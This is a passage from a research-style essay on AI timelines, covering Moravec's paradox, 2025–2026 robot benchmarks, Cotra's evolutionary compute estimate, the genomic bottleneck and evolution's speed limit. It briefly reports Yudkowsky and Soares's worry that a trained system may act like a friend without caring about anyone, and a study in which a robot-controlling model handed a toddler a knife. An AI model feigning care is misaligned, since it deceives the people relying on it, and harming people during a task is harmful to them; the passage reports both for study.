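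That would leave Deery's argument plausible as a claim about human-like cognition. Deery's phrase "in anything like the way" is about how a system thinks. Hunger, fear and the need for allies influence what people notice, remember and care about, so a system that has only read about these things probably doesn't think as people do. To apply to human-level performance, the argument also needs the premise that most intellectual work requires survival needs or something equivalent. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on whether its author has such needs.

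A defender could try to supply the premise. Work that lasts for months takes persistence and a sense of what matters, and in people these may depend on evolved drives. Machines may remain poor at long projects for this reason. But trainers can reward the completion of long tasks too, so the defender would have to explain why that will keep failing for decades.

### Why gradient descent need not repeat evolution's solutions

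Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a good copy of the ancestral environment would produce a human-like mind. They think evolution would almost certainly give different results if it ran again from roughly the jellyfish stage, and biologists do not yet know everything that caused the original results. Training AI systems in simulated tribes would add another difference, because gradient descent would replace natural selection.

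They expect this to matter because the genome is small. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a small genome cannot hold a complete guide to faking friendship. Genes that make an animal a real friend are a simpler way to get the same effect. A network trained by gradient descent can store far more conversational patterns, so there is much less pressure to find the simple solution, and the resulting system may act like a friend without caring about anyone.

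This argument concerns how closely AI will resemble humans, not how soon it will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI will soon surpass people, partly because they think it won't share human motives. Their one guess about ability is that the language models of 2024 relied on a vast number of fairly shallow patterns. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it performs only about 500 steps in a row for each piece of a word it writes. It can exceed that limit by writing out its reasoning and building on it. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares found the newest models somewhat less shallow, and they expected the gap with humans to close eventually.

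### Moravec's paradox

A different driving force might also change the order in which machines gain abilities without delaying all of them. The best-known claim of this kind is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

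Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, so people do both very well and without effort. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought it seems hard only because people are not yet good at it. If so, engineers should find seeing and moving the hardest skills to reproduce.

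The economist Ege Erdil (2024) gives two examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find very hard to do in their heads, but programs did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. His general claim is weaker than Moravec's, since he says only that difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for machines.

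Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it depends on which tasks researchers find interesting. If there were 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups (easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines), knowing that a task is easy for people would not help predict whether it is easy for machines. But researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the remaining 50, every task that is easy for people would be hard for machines, and vice versa, so the paradox would seem to be a law. The objection works against Moravec's version but not Erdil's, because the correlation between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is zero across all 100 tasks.

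### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of robots that handle objects mostly fit Moravec's claim. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten control programs on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots, such as inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The best program succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its trials. Human experts who steered the same robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the limit was the programs rather than the robots' arms. On 42 simulated tasks, the best of 30 programs succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time and the human experts 76 per cent. The experts had more than a thousand hours of practice, which makes them a demanding standard, but the difference is still very large.

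General-purpose models have since done better than specialised ones on some of these tests, though partly because knowledge also improves scores. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, briefly led RoboDojo's simulated ranking. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it led because it excelled at tasks that need some schooling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but it struggled with tasks that need precise movement.

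*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested ten general models on both planning and manipulation. Astra completed 80.3 per cent of the planning tasks but 41.8 per cent of the manipulation tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored about 48 per cent on each. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap in Astra's scores may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between them.

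*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, testing five of Anthropic's Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios in writing and through a simulated robot's cameras. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figures aren't estimates of how often such failures would happen in a real home, but they suggest that competence in text carries over poorly to physical settings.

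In running, however, robots have beaten human record times. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control, according to Bell's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026). The human record was about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took more than three times as long as Honor's. In August another robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). It then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over.

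These results fit poorly with Moravec's explanation. Animals were navigating hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands, so on his account navigation should be harder for robots than handling objects. But Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots already navigate commercially in warehouses, on city streets and under water, while most manipulation remains in the laboratory. Their explanation is that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

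The same explanation covers exceptions within manipulation. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a claim by the French company Gobano Robotics that its robot folded towels for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5 per cent, at 68 per cent of a human worker's output. The robot did only this, in an industrial laundry where every item was a white towel. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, the robotics lecturer Wai-keung Fung (2026) points out that no robot can yet reliably do a household's laundry from basket to ironing board, because clothes vary and change shape when picked up.

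Physical Intelligence proposes missing data as another cause. People rarely write down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because nobody can put it into words. Human text therefore passes on mathematics much better than manual skill. The company trained its robots on everyday jobs such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, with less than nine hours of new data for most jobs. The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, while a model without earlier training on robot data never succeeded.

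The robot maker Figure reported a similar effect in September 2026. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, its robots completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes after pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, and 9 per cent without it. Both companies were testing their own products, so the success rates may be flattering. The comparisons with and without the extra data are more informative. They suggest that a skill's difficulty depends less on its age than on how many examples of it are available for a machine to learn from.

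If data is the obstacle, the length of the delay depends on how fast companies collect it. Computer vision was once a standard example of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that it stopped being one after a breakthrough in about 2012. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine.

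Robots' slow progress with laundry affects a timeline for human-level machine intelligence only if the definition includes physical work, since a machine could match people at most intellectual work and still be unable to hang up a mug. Forecasters who include physical work have reason to be cautious, because earlier predictions about robots were far too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

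## Blind search over millions of years and deliberate design

The reader of 2008 treated evolution's millions of years as a warning to engineers, who would attempt the same feat in a few lifetimes, but also granted that evolution has no foresight, while engineers can reflect on a design and work quickly. The number of years evolution took is therefore a poor measure of the difficulty. It would be more useful to know how much work evolution did and how much of it designers have to repeat.

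### How much computation evolution used

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra treated evolution as one huge computation and estimated how many FLOP all nervous systems had performed between the first animals with neurons and modern humans:

total = duration × nervous systems alive at any one time × computation per nervous system

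Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. To estimate the number of nervous systems, she assumed the average ancestor was tiny and about as common as nematodes are today. Estimates of the nematode population run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she used 10²¹. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has roughly 7,500 synapses, and she assumed each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s.

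All the worms together then perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. A million chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need about three trillion years to match that total.

The total depends heavily on assumptions nobody can check, such as how much detail of a neuron a simulation must include. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the computation needed to simulate one neuron at about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model and 1.2 million FLOP/s for one that reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so the simple model gives about 3 × 10⁵ FLOP/s per worm and the realistic one about 3.6 × 10⁸. With everything else unchanged, evolution's total rises from 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² FLOP with the simple model, and to 3.6 × 10⁴⁵ with the realistic one. Models that treat the parts of a cell separately would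 add another factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. Animals evolved in a complicated world, and rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that world too. Nobody knows how large this correction should be. If simulating each animal's surroundings takes as much computation as simulating its nervous system, the total doubles. If it takes a million times as much, the total rises to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

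Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate in different units. They assumed that 10²⁵ neurons, about a tenth of them in insects, were active throughout a billion years. They calculated that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate all of this in one year, although their listed inputs give a low end of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would need about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ FLOP/s and about 190 years to reach 10⁴⁴. If engineers had to repeat evolution's computation in full, the reader's "few lifetimes" would have been a reasonable guess.

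### What a designer could leave out

There are strong reasons to think that engineers need not repeat evolution's search in full. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom describe how much of the selection acted on other traits. Animals' immune systems have to keep evolving because parasites do. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection has to remove them every time. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn, so intelligence brings little advantage. Selection can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves, where an engineer would notice the problem and try something else.

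Cotra added that the number of animals depends on how many the environment can feed, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Luck also strongly affects how many offspring an animal leaves, whereas an engineer can test candidates directly for the ability she wants.

Simulating the environment could take little computation for similar reasons. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter suggests that artificial evolution might consist of playing fairly simple games for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. But they could not say how much all these efficiencies would reduce the computation needed, and thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of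 ten).

Results from AI suggest that engineers can be more efficient than evolution. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP in training. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second. Cotra argued that if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be only as capable as the first animals with neurons, probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. StarCraft is only a game, but language models that have since solved olympiad problems are stronger evidence, because no company could afford anything close to 10⁴¹ FLOP to train them.

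Unlike evolution, these models could learn from text by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so part of the saving may come from using evolution's results and not from searching better. That would still be a saving, but it would give less reason to expect similar savings for skills that people have never written down.

Cotra used 10⁴¹ FLOP as a cautious figure near the top of a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as no longer plausible. The figure makes sense as a ceiling only if evolution would usually produce intelligence with that much computation, and intelligence may instead have evolved on Earth through extreme luck.

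### What human existence can show

Some philosophers and technologists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the reader's starting point. Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that because a blind process produced intelligence, clever engineers should manage it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom set out one version like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not very hard for an evolutionary process.
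3. If that is so, producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The third step assumes a good deal about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom say it needs evidence of its own, but they are mainly concerned with the second step. Suppose that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve must live on one of those planets, and will find that it evolved there. They would find the same if nearly every planet with life produced it. The observation is certain under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it favors neither.

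This weakens the case for short timelines, but it also makes evolution's 600 million years a less reliable measure of difficulty. If Earth was lucky, evolution would typically take vastly longer to produce intelligence, and an engineer who reran it once, with all 10⁴¹ FLOP, would almost certainly fail. Searching as evolution did would then be even harder than the reader's argument implies.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The analysis above uses the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some relevant kind. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, is that they should also favour hypotheses under which more observers exist.

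Shulman and Bostrom compare the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of heads is now 100/101, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails. Under the self-indication assumption, before you learn your room number you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the number cancels that difference, so the probability of heads is one half.

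The self-indication assumption, applied to evolution, makes easy intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as hard intelligence for someone who first thought them equally likely. No ordinary evidence from biology could outweigh that. This would be a lot to learn from merely existing, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find it objectionable. They therefore look for evidence that would also count under the self-sampling assumption.

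### Crows, octopuses and hard steps

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, provides evidence of this kind. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they are not bound to find it in other branches of the tree of life. If something like it evolved repeatedly, that is evidence that intelligence was not very hard to evolve.

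The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The human lineage split from the crow lineage about 300 million years ago and from the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution seems to have produced complex learning several times from very simple beginnings, so that step probably did not require extraordinary luck.

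The evidence leaves open how hard the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of this kind may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins that the common ancestor already had. No lineage except the human one has reached human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last steps are hard, or only that the first species to get there takes over the niche and drives its rivals extinct.

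In slides on the same question, Shulman offers three explanations of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. An octopus's intelligence may also work in a way that could never develop into the human kind, much as a chess program beats every human player without being a step towards general intelligence.

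The timing of evolution's steps provides a check on the idea that the last stretch was hard. Robin Hanson used an analogy with locks to explain why the hardest steps should look about equally long to observers who exist only because every step succeeded. In a version of his example, a burglar has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. Even if one lock takes an hour on average and another takes a million years, both will have taken a fraction of an hour in the successful attempts, because any burglar who was slow at either ran out of time.

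The mathematics is simple if each step must wait for the previous one and has a constant small chance of happening. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, and the planet may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence appears at some point in such a period, the share on which it appears this early is therefore:

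(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

With three hard steps the share is 52 per cent, with seven 22 per cent, and with twenty about 1 per cent, so our early arrival would be surprising if there had been dozens. Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the spacing that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it makes it unlikely that human thought depends on a long series of recent lucky inventions, each of which engineers would have to find again. But one hard step might be enough to delay them, and some kinds of bad luck would not show up in the model. For example, if most planets quickly develop a type of nervous system that can never lead to high intelligence, and Earth happened to get a better one, the timing would look the same.

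### What people design and what training finds

Engineers who build a modern neural network reflect on only a small part of the result. They choose the architecture (how the units connect), the data and the objective (the measure of error or reward). Gradient descent then sets billions of connection strengths that no engineer has thought about individually. It has no more foresight than evolution, since it only follows the slope from the network's current state. The reader of 2008 pictured AI as the work of engineers who reflect on a design, but contrasting that with a blind process is misleading for AI today, because the engineers are setting up a blind search.

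Gradient descent gets much better feedback than natural selection does, because it gets separate feedback on every connection. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. That single number reflects everything an animal did in its life, as well as its luck. It doesn't show which gene helped, so selection can add only a little information to the genome in each generation.

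A small random change to all *n* connections of a network is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. Even when it helps, it typically reduces the error by only about 1/√*n* as much as a step of the same length in the direction that reduces error fastest, or about 1/32,000 as much for a billion connections. Evolution makes up for some of this by testing huge numbers of animals at once, but each test takes a lifetime, whereas a computer can take many training steps in a day.

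Deliberate design has a smaller advantage over evolution on long tasks. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, but when a model works on a project for weeks and gets a single reward at the end, its trainer has little more information than evolution had from the number of offspring. People can help by rewarding intermediate steps, but only if they can recognise good ones. The speed-up over evolution therefore varies by task, and it is probably smallest for the long, poorly defined work that people still do better than machines.

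### The small capacity of the genome

Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks AI researchers put too much faith in learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that evolution favors learning only when it leads to better performance in the end, for instance because each animal has to find out where the fruit grows in its own forest. If two species end up equally capable, but one is nearly competent at birth while the other needs a month of learning, the first will lose fewer young and breed sooner.

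Anything innate has to pass through the genome, which Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". The human brain, in his round figures, has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if it stored nothing else, it could hold only about one part in 600,000 of the list, or one part in 3.7 million with Stone's higher count of synapses. The genome of *C. elegans* could hold the worm's full list, because its 7,000 or so connections would fit into about 7 kilobytes.

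The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a plan of the finished brain. A rule can be very short, such as "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours". Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful, because a genome with no room for special cases has to encode rules that work widely. For example, the visual cortex is wired much like the auditory cortex.

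The human genome that evolution produced holds at most about 750 megabytes, much of which has nothing to do with the brain, so engineers might not have much to rediscover and could finish sooner. But a short answer can still take a long time to find. Nobody could guess a thirty-digit code in a lifetime, for example. Cotra doubted for a similar reason that researchers would soon design a network as compact as the genome. Such a network would take far less computation to train, so she thought somebody would already have designed one if it were easy.

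Zador compares training a neural network to evolution as well as to childhood learning. In animals, he distinguishes an outer loop, in which evolution shapes the brain over generations, from an inner loop, in which one animal learns during its life. Training a network from random connections has to do the work of both, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". Karpathy makes much the same point when he calls pretraining a "crappy evolution".

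The substitute is crude partly because it has no bottleneck. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as a human genome. A network of that size can memorise a great deal that a genome would have to leave out. If Zador is right about the benefits of compression, this may be one reason networks need so many examples.

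His forecast has held up less well than his analysis. He wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first. He expected the step from mouse to human intelligence to be short, because the two species share the same basic neurobiology. Progress instead came in nearly the reverse order. Language models reached high-school and then olympiad mathematics while robots still could not reliably load a dishwasher.

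Zador also argued that what we call general intelligence is a narrow set of human capacities, and that only a machine built much like a brain could match it. He pointed out that an aeroplane cannot dive into the water and catch a fish, as some birds can. This is a good argument about human-like cognition, but it has become weaker as a claim about performance in intellectual work with each skill that networks very unlike brains have acquired. It may still prove right about the skills that remain.

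### Words heard in childhood and text used in training

Data efficiency is the advantage of the brain that researchers cite most often. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous estimate for many families, will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 225 billion words, or roughly 3,000 times what the child heard. Cotra calculated that a person would need roughly 3,000 years to read it all, and companies have since trained models on trillions of tokens.

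The gap is larger in games. Professional StarCraft players typically train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Zador gives the example of a vision system that trained on more than ten million pairs of questions and answers about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to collect that many in a year.

Counting only words slightly favors children in the comparison, because they also see, hear and touch. Kokotajlo cited an estimate that the senses send the brain about 10⁷ bits per second, which comes to 10¹⁶ bits over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-3's tokens carry at most about 16 bits each, or 5 × 10¹² bits in total. By this measure the person has received about 2,000 times as much data as the model, and the human advantage disappears. But most of those bits are repetitive, since one moment's view of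 a room differs little from the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data cannot explain how children learn language from so few words.

Evolution helps explain the difference. A child's brain does not start with random connections, and Zador argues that its inborn circuits provide a scaffold for learning language quickly. The genome is far too small to contain the text GPT-3 read, so it must supply ways of learning rather than the knowledge itself. It may be fairer to compare how an adult and a pretrained network learn something new. GPT-3 could already learn some simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Kokotajlo wondered whether humans learn from little data mostly for the same reason, because they draw on a lifetime of earlier experience.

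The household trials by Physical Intelligence in 2025 and Figure in 2026 fit this idea, because pretrained robots did far better in both than robots without pretraining. But the pretrained robots still failed nearly half the time, whereas most adults can learn to use an unfamiliar key in a minute or two.

### Whether the gap in data efficiency delays AI

Kokotajlo had suggested that data efficiency might rescue the argument for long timelines, if powerful AI needs it and engineers will not achieve it soon. In the comments on his essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected that neural networks would not become as data-efficient as people, because evolution can build in prior knowledge that engineers will find harder to supply. But he did not conclude that powerful AI was out of reach, because engineers could make up for the missing knowledge with more data. More data requires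 more computation, so he preferred to forecast from the supply of computation.

This led Kokotajlo to a stronger version of the argument than his own. Even if AI can do without data efficiency in the long run, AI that arrives soon cannot, because there will not yet be enough computation to make up for the inefficiency. If the available computation keeps growing, it will eventually be enough. How long that takes depends on how much is needed and how fast the supply grows.

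Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed about how much compute training would take, partly because they differed on how long a model has to act before anybody can tell whether a change has improved it. For predicting text this takes about a second, but for a skill such as learning a new job it might take months, and if every piece of training data had to last that long, training would take millions of times more compute. Kokotajlo thought that nearly all the training could consist of short prediction tasks, with a small amount of practice on long tasks at the end. Shah took this possibility seriously but gave it less weight. When he assumed that short feedback was always enough, his median date for transformative AI became about ten years earlier, 2041. Kokotajlo made the same assumption, along with other changes, and got 2031.

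Another issue was how much data a network as large as the brain would need. Researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. Kokotajlo at first inferred from them that a network with 10¹⁵ connections would need about 10¹⁵ pieces of data. A third participant pointed out that this depended on what counts as a piece. The researchers had counted single tokens, but they could just as well have counted passages of a thousand tokens, and the same graph would have given 10¹². The laws describe how error changes as a given kind of network grows, and they cannot determine how much experience a brain, or a machine with a brain's abilities, needs.

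Later progress supports Shah's view that machines can gain a great deal of ability without learning from as few examples as children do. Companies supplied the extra examples, which proved practical for mathematics and programming. This is still difficult where examples are scarce, as in controlling a robot's hands, or where each one takes months to complete, as in running a research project. In such work, the need for many examples can still cause a long delay, unless pretraining on other material reduces the number required.

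## How innovations are combined in evolution and in engineering

The speed of a search also depends on how it combines improvements. The third difference on the 2008 reader's list is that evolution combines improvements through sex, while engineers share information. The reader didn't say whether this favours evolution or engineering. Sex might be a powerful method that engineers lack, or a poor substitute for sharing information.

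### Why combining matters

Suppose two mutations, A and B, would each help an animal, and each arises about once every ten generations in a population of a million. In a species without sex, an animal inherits everything from one parent. If A and B arise in different families, the families compete, and usually one of the mutations dies out. For an animal to have both, B has to arise again among the descendants of the first animal with A. If there were always only a hundred of these descendants, B would take about 100,000 generations on average to arise among them.

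In a sexual species, an animal with mutation A can mate with an animal with mutation B. If each parent has one copy of its mutation, about a quarter of their offspring inherit both. This reshuffling of two parents' genes, called recombination, can combine improvements that arose in different animals.

Recombination should help more in larger populations, where several useful mutations are more likely to be spreading at once. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* (2004) describes a model of bacteria in which picking up genes from the surroundings made evolution much faster in populations of intermediate size. This broadly fits laboratory experiments in which recombination helped larger populations of microorganisms more than smaller ones, although recombination worked differently in those experiments.

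### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay estimated the size of the advantage in 1999. He represented a genome as a string of *G* bits, each either good (1) or bad (0), and defined an animal's fitness as the number of good bits. In his model, the population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies.

Without sex, children differ from their parent only through new mutations. MacKay found that a population reproducing this way gains at most about one bit of information per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits.

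The square root comes from how much the animals vary. If the bits start at random, the average animal has *G*/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the worse half of a bell curve raises the average of the rest by about 0.8 standard deviations:

gain per generation ≈ 0.8 × √*G*/2 = 0.4√*G*

The survivors then mate, and each child receives a random mixture of its parents' bits. The children therefore vary almost as much as the previous generation did, so the next round of deaths brings a similar gain. Without recombination, most of this variation would be gone after a few rounds, because the population would consist of near-copies of a few successful individuals.

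For a genome of 10⁸ bits, √*G* is 10⁴, so the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation, or about 4,000 in the first generation by the formula above. Gains shrink as fewer bad bits remain, but if the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, the genome still goes from half good to almost entirely good in roughly 20,000 generations. At one bit per generation, that would take 50 million generations.

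### The dispute over evolution's speed limit

Other people had put the limit at about one bit per generation, with or without sex. Yudkowsky (2007) explained the reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has reduced 16 possibilities to 2, which is three halvings, or three bits. In general, *N* children per couple allow log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. He put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit, shared among all the genes under selection.

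He then tried to calculate how much useful information a genome can hold. Copying errors constantly damage genes, and he assumed that removing one harmful mutation takes one death on average. Mammals make about one error for every 10⁸ DNA letters they copy. With about one bit of selection available, he concluded that selection could protect at most about 10⁸ meaningful letters. At two bits each, that is 25 megabytes, a small part of the 750 megabytes in the whole human genome.

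Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument, and it didn't give the result he expected. In the simulation, each couple had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Jeff, another reader of Yudkowsky's blog, described the same relationship in a summary of MacKay's work. If *m* is the chance of an error in each bit, the largest genome that selection can maintain is on the order of 1/*m* without sex and 1/*m*² with it. For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the limit with sex is about 10¹⁶ bits, far larger than the human genome.

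The flaw was the assumption that one death removes one mutation. As *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains, animals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die, so each death can remove more than the average number. Suppose animals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the worse half die, the survivors carry about 92, so the population can withstand eight new mutations per animal per generation. With an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, it can withstand about 80. The number of new mutations a population can withstand therefore grows with the square root of the number it already carries. If that existing number is proportional to genome size *G*, the genome reaches its limit when the number of new mutations, *mG*, is about √*G*, so the maximum size is about 1/*m*².

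Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation of 25 megabytes but still believed that evolution is slow, because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation. The simulations don't establish how fast real species evolve, because Wei Dai used mutation rates of 3 to 14 per cent per bit, millions of times higher than in mammals, and survival in both programs depended on fitness with no role for luck.

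Robert Worden derived the one-bit limit for sexual species in 1995 and defended it in a reply to MacKay. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, objects mainly to the assumption that good bits add up. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and its folding is not a sum of independent contributions from each letter of its gene. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme in it, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, than a sum.

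Worden's objection only partly succeeds. In MacKay's model, which animals survive depends only on their ranking. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so small multiplicative effects give the same kind of ranking as additive ones. MacKay also tried a version in which genes interacted in pairs, and the gain was still on the order of √*G*. But the objection does hold for parts that are useless unless all the others are in place, and the brain may have many of these. Worden also points out that useful gene variants are rare and that evolution needs many generations to find each one, whereas in MacKay's recombination model half the bits are good from the start.

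In a set of slides titled *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Watkins suggests a way to reconcile these views. He treats selection as a channel that carries information into the genome, and concludes that its capacity is much higher with sexual reproduction than without it. However, a species can use this capacity only if its genetic information is spread over many genes. Recombination might therefore speed up the adjustment of a trait like height, which depends on many genes with small effects, far more than the invention of a new organ.

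MacKay and Worden also measure different things. MacKay counts good bits in the genome, while Worden counts information that appears in the animal's body or behaviour. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, the species gains one bit in Worden's sense when all its members have blue eyes. Thousands of DNA letters could change while the species gains very little information of this kind.

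The dispute affects estimates of how much information evolution could have added to the human brain's design. Worden expects evolution to have added less than one bit per generation. If a generation lasts 25 years, the past two million years contain 80,000 generations, so the additions would total less than 10 kilobytes. At 1,000 bits per generation, the limit would be 10 megabytes. On Worden's figures, most of the human brain's design was already present in other mammals, so engineers who could match those animals would have little left to find, although it could still be hard to find. If MacKay is closer to the truth, evolution was a more powerful search than its slow pace suggests, and its results may be harder to match.

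### Genes that work well with many others

A serious drawback of recombination is that it also breaks up good combinations. An animal with an outstanding set of genes passes only half of them to each child. In *Sex as an Algorithm*, Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) compare believing that sex exists to create outstanding combinations to watching a man throw back every fish he catches and concluding that he wants to feed his family.

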